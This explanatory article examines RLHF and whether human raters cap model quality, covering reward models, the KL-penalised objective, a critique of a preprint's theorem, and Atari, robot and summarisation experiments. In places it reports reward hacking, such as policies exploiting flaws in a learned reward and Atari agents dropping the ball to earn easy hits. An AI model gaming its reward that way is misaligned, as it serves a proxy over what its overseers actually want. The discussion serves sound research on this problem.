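# Reinforcement learning from human feedback: do the human raters set a ceiling on the model?

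## How a model is trained on human judgements

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgements of its outputs. Raters compare the model's outputs and say which is better. A second network learns to predict their judgements, and further training shifts the model towards outputs that this network scores highly. Researchers developed the method on simulated robots and video games. It became widely known through ChatGPT, which OpenAI said it had trained this way. RLHF suits tasks where nobody can write down a formula for a good result, such as writing a helpful answer or a clear summary. Researchers disagree about whether the raters also limit how good the model can become.

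### Policies and rewards

In reinforcement learning, a learner improves by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts so that it takes the actions that earned more reward more often. It chooses actions according to a policy, which gives a probability to every available action in each situation. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) uses the example of a thermostat that earns a point whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F. At first, it switches the heater on and off at random, and the temperature swings wildly. After many rounds, it learns to turn the heater on when the room is cold and off when it is warm, because that policy earns more points.

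For a language model, the situation is the prompt, the action is the whole reply, and the reward is one number for that reply. Before reinforcement learning begins, the model has already learned from a very large body of text how text tends to continue. It therefore already assigns a probability to every possible reply, and reinforcement learning adjusts those probabilities.

Most of what people want from a machine is harder to state as a reward than what they want from a thermostat. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, gave the examples of a robot that cleans a table or scrambles an egg. An engineer would have to express "clean" as a function of the robot's sensor readings, and a robot trained on a rough attempt often earns the reward without doing what anyone wanted. The paper proposed learning the reward from people instead.

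### Demonstrations, ratings, comparisons and corrections

People can tell a model what they want by demonstrating the task (writing the ideal reply), rating a single output, picking the best of two or more outputs, or correcting an output. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) lists further channels, including facial expressions and emergency stops, and sorts them partly by how much the person has to do. A person comparing outputs only has to judge them, while a person correcting an output does part of the task and a person demonstrating does all of it.

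Training on demonstrations usually means supervised fine-tuning, which adjusts the model so that the demonstrator's reply, word by word, becomes more probable. The model scores best when its distribution of replies matches the demonstrators', errors included. Giving probability to a reply better than any the demonstrators wrote slightly lowers the score, because it leaves less probability for the replies in the data. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two examples of how odd this target can be. If half of all people believe some misconception, a model that copies people faithfully would assert it half the time, and a coding assistant should favour the rare good code in its training data over the more common mediocre code. Another approach is to infer from demonstrations what the demonstrator was trying to achieve and train on that, but according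 to Kaufmann and colleagues this also struggles to outperform the demonstrator. These limits concern what the training aims for; the resulting model can be worse or better than the people it copies, and some models do turn out better.

Comparing outputs requires a different ability from producing them. Christiano and colleagues wanted a method for tasks where people can recognise the behaviour they want but cannot demonstrate it. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) note in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, that people often find it much easier to choose between two replies from a language model than to write an ideal one. In an example they take from a public dataset, one model answered a question about who the South African president was with "Jacob Zuma", while another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source. The rater preferred the second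 reply, a choice that required knowing one fact but not writing anything.

Developers ask raters to compare responses rather than give each one a mark out of ten, because a mark depends on the rater's own unstated standard, which differs between people and shifts over an afternoon. In a comparison, the rater judges each response against the other. A single comparison conveys very little, so developers need many of them.

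### The procedure, step by step

Most later work copied the version in OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). OpenAI hired 40 contractors and began with demonstrations, fine-tuning GPT-3, its language model at the time, on example replies to about 13,000 prompts. The resulting model answered instructions passably and was the starting point for RLHF itself.

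The developers first sampled several replies to each of about 33,000 prompts, and the contractors ranked them. Each ranking breaks down into pairwise comparisons, and the developers fitted a reward model to these. A reward model is usually a language model whose last layer has been replaced with one that outputs a single number, the score for a given prompt and reply. The developers then used reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts without human labels. The policy (the model being trained) generated a reply, the reward model scored it, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which keeps each update small, made high-scoring replies more likely. No person reads or scores the replies at this stage.

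As the policy changes, it produces replies unlike those the contractors ranked, and the reward model's scores for them become unreliable. To correct this, developers have the raters rank samples from the current policy, then refit the reward model and train the policy again. Ouyang and colleagues say this cycle can repeat indefinitely, though most of their comparisons came from the models they had trained on demonstrations. In the 2017 experiments on games and simulated robots, Christiano and colleagues ran sampling, rating and training at the same time, and found that new comparisons kept the policy from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward.

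### From choices to scores

How does a pile of "this one is better" become a number? Nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It supposes that each output has a hidden score r, and that a rater's choice is a noisy reading of the gap between two scores:

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the score difference. With equal scores, the rater picks A half the time. If A scores 1 point higher, the rater picks it 73% of the time, rising to 88% for 2 points and 98% for 4. Christiano and colleagues compare this formula to the Elo system in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. Fitting the reward model means searching for the scores that make the raters' actual choices most probable.

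The formula uses only the difference between two outputs' scores, so adding 100 to every score for a prompt changes no prediction, and a score on its own means nothing. That difference measures how reliably raters choose one output over the other, not how much better it is. A small improvement that every rater notices can therefore produce a larger difference than a big improvement that raters can barely detect.

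The formula also implies that raters almost never err when the gap is wide, but people sometimes press the wrong button. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the rater had answered at random.

### What the training aims at

One could train the policy simply to maximise the reward model's score. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) shows that the best policy by that standard gives all its probability to the single top-scoring output (or splits it among several if they tie), even when the reward captures human preferences perfectly. When the reward is imperfect, the policy also shifts towards outputs that the reward model scores wrongly.

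So the usual objective includes a charge for moving away from the starting model:

expected reward − β × KL(trained policy ‖ starting model)

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it is the average, over the trained policy's outputs, of the logarithm of how many times more probable each output is now than it was before training. It is zero if training has not changed the policy. The number β sets the weight of the KL penalty, so a smaller β allows the policy to move further from its starting point to gain reward.

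This objective has an exact solution. For each output y,

best policy(y) = starting probability(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. In words: multiply each output's starting probability by exp(reward/β), then normalise. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a short proof. Some algebra turns the objective into a constant minus β times the KL divergence between the policy and the reweighted distribution above. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the reweighted distribution itself is the unique best choice. Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayes' rule, with the starting model as the prior belief and the reward as the evidence.

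Suppose that for some prompt the starting model gives output A 1% of the time and output B 99% of the time, and that A scores 2 points higher, meaning that raters would choose it over B about 88% of the time. With β = 0.5, the reweighting multiplies the odds of A by exp(4), or about 55. This raises the odds from 1:99 to about 55:99, and A's share to about 36%. With β = 0.25, the multiplier is exp(8), or nearly 3,000, and A's share rises to about 97%.

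In the first case, training stops at 36% even though A is plainly the better output, because beyond that point the added penalty for moving away from the original model exceeds the added reward. If B scores 0 and A scores 2, a policy that always gives A gets 2 points but loses 0.5 × 4.6 for moving so far, which leaves a net score of −0.30. The unchanged model's net score is 0.02. Giving A 36% of the time yields 0.21, the highest net score of any mixture.

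The same sum for other starting points shows how much depends on the first column:

| How often the starting model gives A | After training, β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 time in 100 | 7% | 36% | 97% |
| 1 time in 10,000 | 0.07% | 0.5% | 23% |
| never | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The raters in this example had to prefer A when they saw it, but they didn't have to be able to write it, and the formula has no term for how well they would have done the task themselves. But the starting model had to produce A sometimes, because zero multiplied by anything is still zero. The last row is an idealisation, since a language model gives every string of text some probability above zero. In practice a tiny probability has much the same effect as zero, because the policy learns from outputs it actually samples. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), Nvidia's report on one of its open models, describes drawing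 16 replies per prompt. With 16 draws, a reply with a 1% chance appears at least once about 15% of the time, and one with a one-in-a-million chance almost never appears.

If the developers take the 36% policy as a new starting model and train again with β = 0.5 and the same scores, the odds of A grow by another factor of 55 and its share reaches 97%, the same share that a single round at β = 0.25 would have given. Several rounds can therefore move a policy far from its starting point, provided the scores remain reliable.

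Lambert uses the term "elicitation theory" for the broader idea that this stage of training mostly draws out what the model could already do. He expects it to hold for light training but doubts that it describes frontier models, whose developers now use far more computation for reinforcement learning.

Some developers skip the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues noticed that the formula for the best policy under a given reward can be inverted to give the reward for which a given policy would be best, up to a constant for each prompt. Their method, direct preference optimisation, uses this to train the policy directly on the comparisons. It has the same objective, so in the ideal case it has the same optimum and depends on the starting model in the same way.

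### Rewards that need no rater

An automated reward is a score that a computer works out without a person judging the output, for example by checking who won a game, whether a program passes its tests, or whether a proof checker accepts a proof. A reward model also scores outputs with no person present, but it gets its standard from human choices rather than from a rule. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, notes that a rule costs almost nothing to run and returns the same score every time, whereas a learned reward model is an approximation with errors that the policy can exploit. However, a rule only works when the task has a checkable answer, and open-ended helpfulness mostly has none. Researchers call training a language model on such checks reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR.

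Most developers now use both preference training and RLVR. According to Lambert, preference training mainly shapes style and other qualities that are hard to quantify, while RLVR raises performance where answers can be checked. Tülu 3, an open model from 2024, was trained on about a million example replies, then on about a million preference pairs, and finally with RLVR on about 10,000 prompts. DeepSeek R1, the Chinese reasoning model that made RLVR popular in 2025, relied more heavily on RLVR. It had a long run on checkable reasoning problems early in training, and a final round that mixed automated rewards with preference reward models. Several developers in 2026 train separate specialist models, each with its own reinforcement learning, and then merge their skills into one model.

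The reward often depends on the task. *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (2026), on a model that handles images and text, describes a reward system with two branches. The first compares the output with a correct answer where one exists, as in pointing at an object in a picture. This branch combines rules with another language model, which checks the answers to general visual questions. The second branch uses a learned preference model to judge open-ended writing. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a simpler system with no reward model. Every prompt in its reinforcement learning data came with a programmatic check, and the report says that dropping the reward model removed a source of noise. By contrast, *Nemotron 3 Ultra* uses the name RLVR (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards) for a single stage that covers chat and safety as well as mathematics and code.

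A learned reward model can also score problems that have checkable answers. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) tested ways of combining mathematics problems with chat prompts in the same training. Scoring both with one learned reward model, and no answer checker, kept the gains in mathematics and added most of the gains in open-ended conversation.

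## The argument that raters set a ceiling

Many researchers believe that a model trained on human judgements cannot become much better than the people who judge it. Silver and Sutton (2025) argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that relying on human "prejudgement" usually leads to an "impenetrable ceiling" on performance, because the model cannot discover better strategies that the rater undervalues.

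"Welcome to the Era of Experience" uses "prejudgement" to mean that an expert decides whether a model's proposal is good before anyone has tried it. The paper argues for replacing this with "grounded" rewards, which measure what happened afterwards. A health assistant could earn reward from the user's resting heart rate, and a language tutor from exam results. People can supply grounded rewards too, for example by eating a cake and reporting that it was tasty, whereas an expert who approves the recipe is only predicting the result. Because the objection is to judging an output before its effects are known, it applies to some uses of RLHF more than others. It applies to a rater who approves medical advice that nobody has followed yet, but less to one who laughs at a joke, since that rater has already experienced the joke's effect.

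People also keep a role in the system that Silver and Sutton propose. A user might ask to get fitter, and the system's reward would be based on some combination of the user's heart rate, sleep and steps. The system would then adjust how it combines those signals according to how satisfied the user is. Human feedback still sets the overall goal, and the measurements provide most of the detailed feedback.

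Later in the essay, Silver and Sutton claim more broadly that human-centred reinforcement learning has imposed a ceiling because agents "cannot go beyond existing human knowledge". This is harder to defend, because a mathematician can check and approve a proof that nobody had found before, so rating an output does not restrict the model to what people already know. In support of their claim, they imagine an agent trained on the reasoning and expert answers of 5,000 years ago, which might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits. People got past such ideas by testing them against the world. The example shows how a whole society can share an error, but it applies more to a model that copies experts' answers than to one whose answers experts rate. The essay reports no experiment comparing the same model under human judgement and under grounded rewards.

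The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing* traces the essay back to Sutton's "bitter lesson" of 2019, which held that AI's biggest advances came from machines that learn with a lot of computation and little built-in human knowledge.

Others have made narrower versions of the claim about raters. When OpenAI announced its Superalignment project in 2023, it said that RLHF relies on people's ability to supervise AI, and that people won't be able to reliably supervise systems much smarter than they are. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper et al., 2023) lists people's inability to evaluate difficult tasks well among the method's fundamental problems. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan et al., 2024) says that human performance may be a bottleneck for reward models trained on human preferences, and proposes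 that the model judge its own outputs instead. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, made a similar complaint in August 2024, using the game of Go as his example. In a passage that the programmer Simon Willison quotes, he calls the reward model a proxy for "what looks good to humans", as opposed to the real objective of solving problems correctly.

Silver has since left Google DeepMind to found a company on his version of the idea. *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves* (Kahn, 2026) reports that he left in January 2026 to start Ineffable Intelligence in London. The company raised $1.1 billion in April at a valuation of $5 billion, and *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (Kahn, 2026) reports that by September it had hired six people whom it calls cofounders. This coverage gives his current views mostly second-hand. A person familiar with his plans told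 Kahn that he wants to build a superintelligence that "self-discovers the foundations of all knowledge". According to one of his investors, in Index Ventures' *The Superlearner* (2026), the company's thesis is that human knowledge is itself the ceiling on intelligence. These statements are about human knowledge in general and add no argument about raters to the 2025 essay.

### The three premises

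None of these authors sets the argument out step by step, but it seems to run as follows:

1. Training moves the policy only towards outputs that the reward model scores more highly.
2. Whatever that score tells the policy about quality comes only from the raters.
3. Raters cannot recognise quality above their own level.

Therefore, training cannot reliably raise the true quality of the policy's outputs above the raters' level. True quality means how well an output meets the task's intended standard, regardless of how the raters judge it.

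The premise about the direction of training follows almost directly from the objective, because the KL penalty contains no information about which outputs are good.

It is less obvious that everything in the score comes from the raters. The language model inside a reward model was trained on far more text than any rater has read, and what it learned may help it apply the raters' preferences to replies they never saw. For instance, a rater might prefer factually accurate replies, and the reward model might detect errors that the rater would miss. Whether this happens enough to be useful is a question for experiments.

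The word "reliably" in the conclusion also matters, because a policy can improve in ways that raters can't see if those improvements happen to accompany ones they can see. For example, if raters favour replies with the working written out, the model may make fewer arithmetic errors even if the raters never check the arithmetic. But the training doesn't guarantee this.

Even someone who grants all three premises needs one more step to reach the conclusion. Suppose that 60% of the starting model's replies to some prompt have a true quality of 2 out of 10, 30% have a quality of 5, and 10% have a quality of 8. The average is 3.5. Suppose also that the raters recognise quality only up to 5. This could mean that a reply of quality 8 looks to them exactly as good as one of quality 5, or it could mean that it looks worse. If the KL penalty is very small, the formula for the best policy gives nearly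 all the probability to the top-scoring replies, and tied replies keep their original proportions:

| How raters score the quality-8 replies | What the policy gives after training | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 8 (correctly) | quality 8 every time | 8 |
| 5 (tied with the next best) | quality 5 in 75% of replies, quality 8 in 25% | 5.75 |
| 3 (below the next best) | quality 5 every time | 5 |

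When the raters see a tie, they cannot recognise quality above 5, yet the model's average ends up at 5.75 because the starting model already produced some better replies and training removed the bad ones. More training of the same kind would not help, because an 8 and a 5 now get the same score. The raters therefore limit how far training can steer the model.

The average stops at the raters' level only when they mark the best replies down. In that case, training also removes those replies, which the starting model gave one time in ten. So a strict ceiling requires raters who prefer worse work, at least in some cases. Silver and Sutton's word "underappreciated" could describe raters who mark the best replies down or raters who don't recognize that those replies are better.

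Kahn gives an example of better work that looked worse. In the second game of its match against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo played move 37, which expert commentators took for a mistake but which later proved to be a key to winning. Raters asked to approve or reject the move might well have rejected it, and a policy trained on their verdicts would have learned not to play it. The commentators were prejudging in Silver and Sutton's sense, since they judged the move before the game was over. After the game, they could easily have said which player had won.

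### Two meanings of "level"

The premise that raters cannot recognise quality above their own level is ambiguous, because "level" can mean how well a rater does the task without help (production level) or how reliably they tell a better output from a worse one (judgement level). A football fan who could not complete a pass in a professional match can still see that one midfielder passes better than another, so the fan's production level is low but their judgement level is fairly high.

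If "level" means the level at which raters can produce work themselves, the argument assumes that people cannot recognise work better than their own. That assumption is false for many tasks, including those for which Christiano and colleagues designed their method. If it were true, RLHF could not reliably produce a model that outperforms its raters at the task.

If "level" means the raters' level of judgement, the premise is true almost by definition. It implies that training cannot reliably improve the model in respects that the raters fail to judge correctly. The model could still become much better at the task than any of its raters. For example, it could write better summaries than all of them, as long as they could still tell which of two summaries was better.

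The argument sounds strongest when "level" changes meaning halfway through. A reader accepts the premise because people obviously can't reward what they can't recognise, then takes the conclusion to be that the model can't outperform people. Published statements differ in which meaning they use. Yuan and colleagues speak of human performance, which suggests they mean how well people can do the task. OpenAI, like Casper and colleagues, was concerned with supervision and evaluation, and therefore with how well people can judge the results. Silver and Sutton's sentence about underappreciated strategies is also about judgement, but their sentence about existing human knowledge fits neither meaning well.

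Raters also judge some qualities better than others. The same rater may easily tell a program that runs from one that crashes, but have no idea which of two working programs is easier to break into. A model trained on this rater's choices could become excellent at writing programs that run while making no progress on security. How well the rater judges also depends on how large the difference between the programs is, how long the rater has to look, and whether the rater can run them before choosing. Anyone who claims that raters set a ceiling therefore has to specify the task and the conditions under which they judge.

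### An attempt at a proof

Rodriguez Dominguez (2026) tries to formalize the argument mathematically in a preprint, *Human Supervision as an Information Bottleneck*. The author heads quantitative analysis at a Spanish bank and is a doctoral student in computer science. The paper's central result, the "Human-Bounded Intelligence" theorem, is that a model trained only on human signals keeps a certain amount of error no matter how large it is or how much data it gets.

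In the paper's set-up, every input has a true answer that the learner never sees. The learner sees a human signal instead, such as a label or a ranking, which depends on the true answer but may lose or distort part of it. The theorem concerns the model's excess risk, which is its average error minus the lowest average error that any model of its kind could achieve. Apart from some technical conditions, it rests on these assumptions:

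- All the information about the true answers that is available in training reaches the learner through the human signal.
- With enough data, training finds a model that fits the human signal as well as any model can.
- Every model that fits the human signal best is worse than the truly best model, by at least some positive amount γ.

Training ends at a model that fits the human signal best. Every such model is worse than the truly best one by at least γ, so the trained model's excess risk stays at or above γ.

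The reasoning is valid, but the last assumption already contains the result. The dispute is over whether the model that raters like best is also the best model, and the theorem assumes it is not. The proof does not use the assumption about information that gives the paper its title.

Rodriguez Dominguez derives similar limits in six mathematical frameworks and presents their agreement as support for the theory. Several of these derivations start from much the same assumption. The operator derivation (operators are mathematical maps from inputs to outputs) assumes that what people convey differs from the truth, then concludes that a model that learns from it also differs from the truth. The PAC-Bayes derivation, which uses a standard method for bounding a learner's error on new data, assumes the gap γ directly.

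The paper also attributes part of the error floor to random noise in the labels, but this does not fit its own illustrative example. In that example, the human signal is the true value plus noise that averages to zero and possible distortions, and the learner minimises squared error. Without the distortions, the model that best fits the noisy signals predicts the true values. If thousands of people guess the weight of an ox and their errors average to zero, the best fit to their guesses is the ox's actual weight. Noise of this kind slows learning but does not create a permanent error floor.

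The theorem's floor applies to excess risk, which measures how far a model falls short of the best possible model. Despite the theorem's name, a model at that floor can therefore outperform humans. Suppose the best possible model would misdiagnose 1% of patients, doctors misdiagnose 20%, and a model trained on doctors' judgements misdiagnoses 5%. The trained model's excess risk is four percentage points. Even if the theorem correctly implied that this gap was permanent, the model would still make only a quarter as many errors as the doctors.

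The paper's Theorem 7, which addresses RLHF directly, models the raters' score for a policy as the policy's true value plus a bias. The theorem states that, under mild technical conditions, if the bias differs between policies, the policy the raters score highest must have a lower true value than the best policy.

Raters whose bias varies between policies can still choose the best one. Suppose policy A has a true value of 1 and policy B has a true value of 0, and the raters' bias adds 1 to A's score and nothing to B's. The raters score A at 2 and B at 0, so they choose A, which also has the higher true value. Allowing mixtures of the two policies doesn't change this, because always choosing A is still best by both the raters' scores and true value.

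The mistake comes at the end of the proof. Rodriguez Dominguez compares the bias of the raters' favourite policy with that of a truly best policy, then extends the comparison to every policy and concludes that the bias must be constant. But the comparison only works between equally good policies, because a worse policy can have a different bias without becoming the raters' favourite.

The raters' bias creates a gap only if it favours a worse policy by more than that policy's shortfall in true value. If policy A has a true value of 1 and policy B has a true value of 0, raters who judge A correctly but overrate B by 0.5 still choose A. If they overrate B by 1.5, they choose B and lose a full point of true value. Many rating mistakes cause no loss because they don't change which policy scores highest.

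### The paper's experiments

The experiments in the preprint are small and give the theory little support. In the first set, Rodriguez Dominguez trained three small reward models on 1,000 pairs of replies from a public dataset of human preferences and tested them on 300 more. When trained on human labels alone, the models picked the preferred reply 40% to 44% of the time. Mixing in a score from another small language model raised this to 44% to 47%.

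Accuracy stayed below 50%, the rate expected from a coin toss, in every reported test on this dataset, including those with 16,000 training pairs. Reversing the answers of the weakest model in the first test would have raised its accuracy from 40% to 60%. These results suggest a fault in the set-up, and they cannot show that human supervision caused an error floor. The answers counted as correct in this test were also human preferences, so it had no separate measure of true quality. The paper states that the mixed signal matched or beat human labels at every dataset size, but the mixed signal did slightly worse in 4 of the 12 comparisons.

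In a synthetic test where the true reward was known, accuracy was between 49% and 51% for every mixture of signals. But the error in the learned reward rose as the weight on the simulated human signal increased.

The clearest result comes from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where a learned preference score picked the correct solution over an incorrect one 70% of the time. The alternative signal, whether a solution's final answer matched the answer key, was necessarily right every time. On a set of programming problems, test results also identified the working program every time, while a learned model of coding style, presented as the human signal, picked it 48% of the time. These tests confirm that checking a solution against the correct answer is more accurate than relying on a preference score. None of the experiments trained a policy or measured how well people did the tasks.

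### What survives

Rodriguez Dominguez does make a sound point in the preprint's section on causal models. If two different truths would produce exactly the same human signals, those signals cannot distinguish between them. Suppose a model has to state how many coins are in a sealed jar, and the raters have no idea. They will react to each answer in the same way whether the jar holds 212 coins or 340, so the model cannot learn the right number from their ratings, however many it gets. If it has no other source of information about the jar, a bigger model or more computation will not help.

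The paper's information-theoretic version of the argument relies on the data-processing inequality, a standard result that processing a signal cannot add information about its source. The paper concludes that a trained model's answers can carry no more information about the truth than the human signals did. That would follow if the answers depended only on the training, but they also depend on the question, and a question such as "what is 17 times 24?" determines its own answer. A model that has learned to multiply can get it right even if no rater ever worked out that product.

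Language models also learn from sources other than raters. If someone once counted the coins and published the number, the model may have been trained on that number before any rater saw its answers. Rodriguez Dominguez counts such text as human supervision too, so the theorem's "human" channel includes everything that people have measured and written down, most of which any particular rater does not know. A limit on what can be learned from all human writing is therefore much looser than a limit set by the raters.

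The paper allows for other sources of information, such as running code or looking up documents. If these provide information about the true answer that people did not supply, the paper's error floor can fall, and if they settle the answer completely, the floor disappears. Silver and Sutton want models to learn from measured results for much the same reason.

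## Doing a task and judging it

Some experiments suggest that people can train a model to do a task better than they can do it themselves. Most of the researchers wanted to show that training on human judgements works at all, so few measured how well the raters did the task. In some of these experiments, the raters also rewarded the wrong thing, and the model learned to do it.

### Why judging can be easier than doing

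Suppose a host wants to seat 30 guests at three tables so that nobody shares a table with someone they have quarrelled with. There are about 200 trillion ways to assign the guests, and if there are many quarrels, nearly all of these assignments fail. A guest who could never have found a working plan can still check one in a few minutes by going down the list of quarrels and looking up where each pair sits.

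NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly. For many of these problems, including the seating plan, nobody knows a method that finds a solution quickly in every case. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists, but nobody has proved it. Arithmetic has a small-scale version of the same gap between finding and checking. Finding the factors of 8,051 by trying the prime numbers in order takes 23 divisions, while checking that they are 83 and 97 takes one multiplication.

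Raters in RLHF usually have an easier job than checking a solution, because they only have to say which of two outputs is better. If one seating plan seats five feuding pairs together and another seats two, a rater can prefer the second without knowing whether a perfect plan exists.

A person who is better at judging work than producing it can get results above their own level if something else supplies the candidates. Suppose the true quality of a model's replies follows a bell curve, and the rater's own replies would fall in the middle of it. If the rater judges perfectly and picks the best of 16 replies, the pick will on average be 1.77 standard deviations above the middle, higher than about 96% of the model's replies. If the rater's impressions correlate only 0.5 with true quality, the average pick is still 0.88 standard deviations above the middle, higher than about 81% of the replies.

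### Games, a backflip and bowling

Christiano and colleagues hired contractors to train agents on simulated robots and seven Atari games. The contractors read one or two sentences about each task, then compared pairs of clips one to two seconds long. Each comparison took three to five seconds on average. Their instructions told them to choose the clip "in which better things happen" and to ignore how the player got into that situation. If one clip showed the player shooting an enemy ship and the other showed the player getting shot, the first was better.

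The contractors therefore never had to judge a strategy. A rater watching Pong, a simple table-tennis game, only had to notice that the ball had gone past the opponent's paddle. The learning algorithm then added up the predicted rewards over long stretches of play and searched, over 50 million steps of practice, for ways of moving the paddle that got the ball past the opponent more often.

The researchers also used a synthetic oracle, a program that always prefers the clip with the higher true score, to see how much human error mattered. On the robot tasks, each agent learned from 700 human comparisons, which ranged from half as efficient as the oracle's to equally efficient. With a four-legged robot called Ant, the human comparisons worked better than the oracle's. The researchers had asked the contractors to favour clips where the robot was standing upright, and this helped it learn.

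The Atari agents learned from 5,500 human comparisons each, with more mixed results. In most games, agents trained on human labels did about as well as those trained on the same number of synthetic labels, or slightly worse. In Q*bert, where the player hops around a pyramid changing the colour of its blocks, the agent trained on human labels never got past the first level. The researchers suspected that short clips of this game were confusing to judge.

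In the racing game Enduro, an agent trained on human labels beat one that used the same kind of algorithm and the game's real score. An untrained agent presses buttons at random and hardly ever overtakes another car, so the real score gives it little to learn from, but the contractors who gave the labels rewarded any progress towards overtaking. A different algorithm trained on the real score did about as well as the agent trained on human labels. The human-label result comes from a single run.

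The contractors played each Atari game for five minutes before they began judging, but the paper doesn't compare their scores with the agents'. A backflip is a clearer case of people teaching something they could not do. The researchers themselves taught a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper to do a backflip, land upright and repeat it, using 900 comparisons that took less than an hour. A person demonstrating this would have had to choose the forces at the robot's joints between 10 and 40 times a second. The researchers also used 800 comparisons to teach a two-legged robot to move forward on one leg. There was no score for either behaviour, so the evidence is video of the robots.

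In *Deep TAMER*, Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017) measured how well the raters themselves played the game. Nine people each played two games of Atari Bowling, practised giving feedback for 10 minutes, and then trained an agent for 15 minutes by signalling approval or disapproval while it played. A network learned to predict these signals, and the agent always took the action with the highest predicted approval. Six of the nine agents outscored their trainers, and the other three roughly matched theirs.

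That count is weak evidence on its own, because two games are a poor measure of someone's skill, and about half of the agents would have come out ahead by luck if they had only been as good as their trainers. The averages are more convincing. The average agent passed the average trainer after seven minutes of feedback, and by 15 minutes it had passed the score of a professional game tester from an earlier study. Agents that learned from the game's own score over days of training had reached only 35 to 70 points out of a possible 270.

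Warnell and colleagues noticed that the trainers tended to give feedback only after seeing how many pins had fallen, usually two to four seconds after the throw or spin that mattered. They could therefore judge a throw by counting pins, though playing well required positioning the bowler and timing the spin.

### How good were the humans?

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) reported "superhuman" play in two of nine games without using the games' scores for training. Their agents first imitated recordings of an expert game tester, then improved through comparisons of short clips. The combination beat imitation alone in seven games. In most runs, however, a synthetic oracle made the comparisons. The main results therefore show what an agent can learn from consistent judgements of short clips, rather than how well people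 make those judgements.

The two superhuman results were in Pong and Enduro. The tester was weak at both, losing at Pong by an average of eight points and averaging 641 in Enduro. Imitating the tester held the agents back. Agents that learned from comparisons without seeing any demonstrations scored about 1,600 in Enduro.

The paper's appendices give enough figures to compare the tester with two kinds of agent, both of which had the tester's demonstrations. One kind learned from 6,800 synthetic comparisons, plus some automatic comparisons that favoured the tester's clips over the beginner agent's. The other learned from the game's actual score.

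| Game | Tester's average | Agent trained on comparisons | Agent trained on the real score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 16,204 | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Breakout | 38 | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Hero | 71,023 | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 11 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Q*bert | 89,210 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
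| Seaquest | 74,374 | 500 | 12,400 |

By these averages, the agent trained on comparisons also beat the tester in Breakout, though the paper doesn't count that game. It fell short of the tester in six games. In five of those, the agent trained on the real score fell short too, so replacing the comparisons with a perfect reward would not have been enough. In the sixth, Hero, the agent trained on the real score beat the tester. The two agents did not have equal information, since the comparisons covered less than 1% of the agent's play.

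Ibarz and colleagues also ran the experiment once per setting with human contractors making the comparisons. In most games, the resulting agents did about as well as those trained by the oracle. They did better in Beamrider and clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong.

In Pong and Breakout, the contractors cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, and the agent sometimes let the ball drop to get an easy hit on the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge, they marked down clips in which the character died, although the game has no penalty for dying, and the agent became too passive to explore. The contractors also made some random mistakes, but these failures happened mainly because they rewarded something other than the game's score. Being better at Pong would have helped only if it had also changed which clips they preferred.

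### Summaries, medical answers and office work

Language tasks have no objective score, so researchers ask people which output is better. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained language models to summarise Reddit posts, using about 65,000 comparisons by hired raters. Raters then compared the models' summaries with those that Reddit users had written of their own posts.

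Raters preferred the summaries of a model trained on human comparisons to the original authors' summaries 61% of the time, though the model had only 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). They preferred the summaries of a model ten times larger, which had only learned to imitate the authors' summaries, 43% of the time. The best model trained on comparisons had 6.7 billion parameters. It wrote longer summaries than the authors did, which raters tended to like, but they still preferred its summaries about 65% of the time after a correction for length.

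These results show that training on judgements can take a model past the demonstrations it started from, but not that the model wrote better summaries than its raters could. The demonstrations came from Reddit users summing up their own posts, and raters gave only 23% of them the top mark for overall quality, compared with 45% for the best model. Stiennon and colleagues did not collect a large set of careful summaries from the raters, because it would have cost too much. The raters could improve on at least some existing summaries. When they made small edits to improve them, other raters preferred the edited version 84% of the time.

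Human references can be even easier to beat. For news articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*, the raters preferred the first three sentences of the article to the reference summary. The references were bullet-point highlights from the news sites, and many left out key points that readers would already have known from the headline.

The researchers also tried to improve the raters' judgement. In an earlier project, raters had approved of summaries that the researchers thought were fairly poor. This time, raters had to write down what they took each summary to mean before they saw the post. The researchers discussed disagreements with them and dismissed those who performed worst. In the final evaluation, raters agreed with the researchers 73% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing. Researchers agreed with one another at about the same rate on a separate set of comparisons, so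 much of the disagreement probably came from close or subjective choices.

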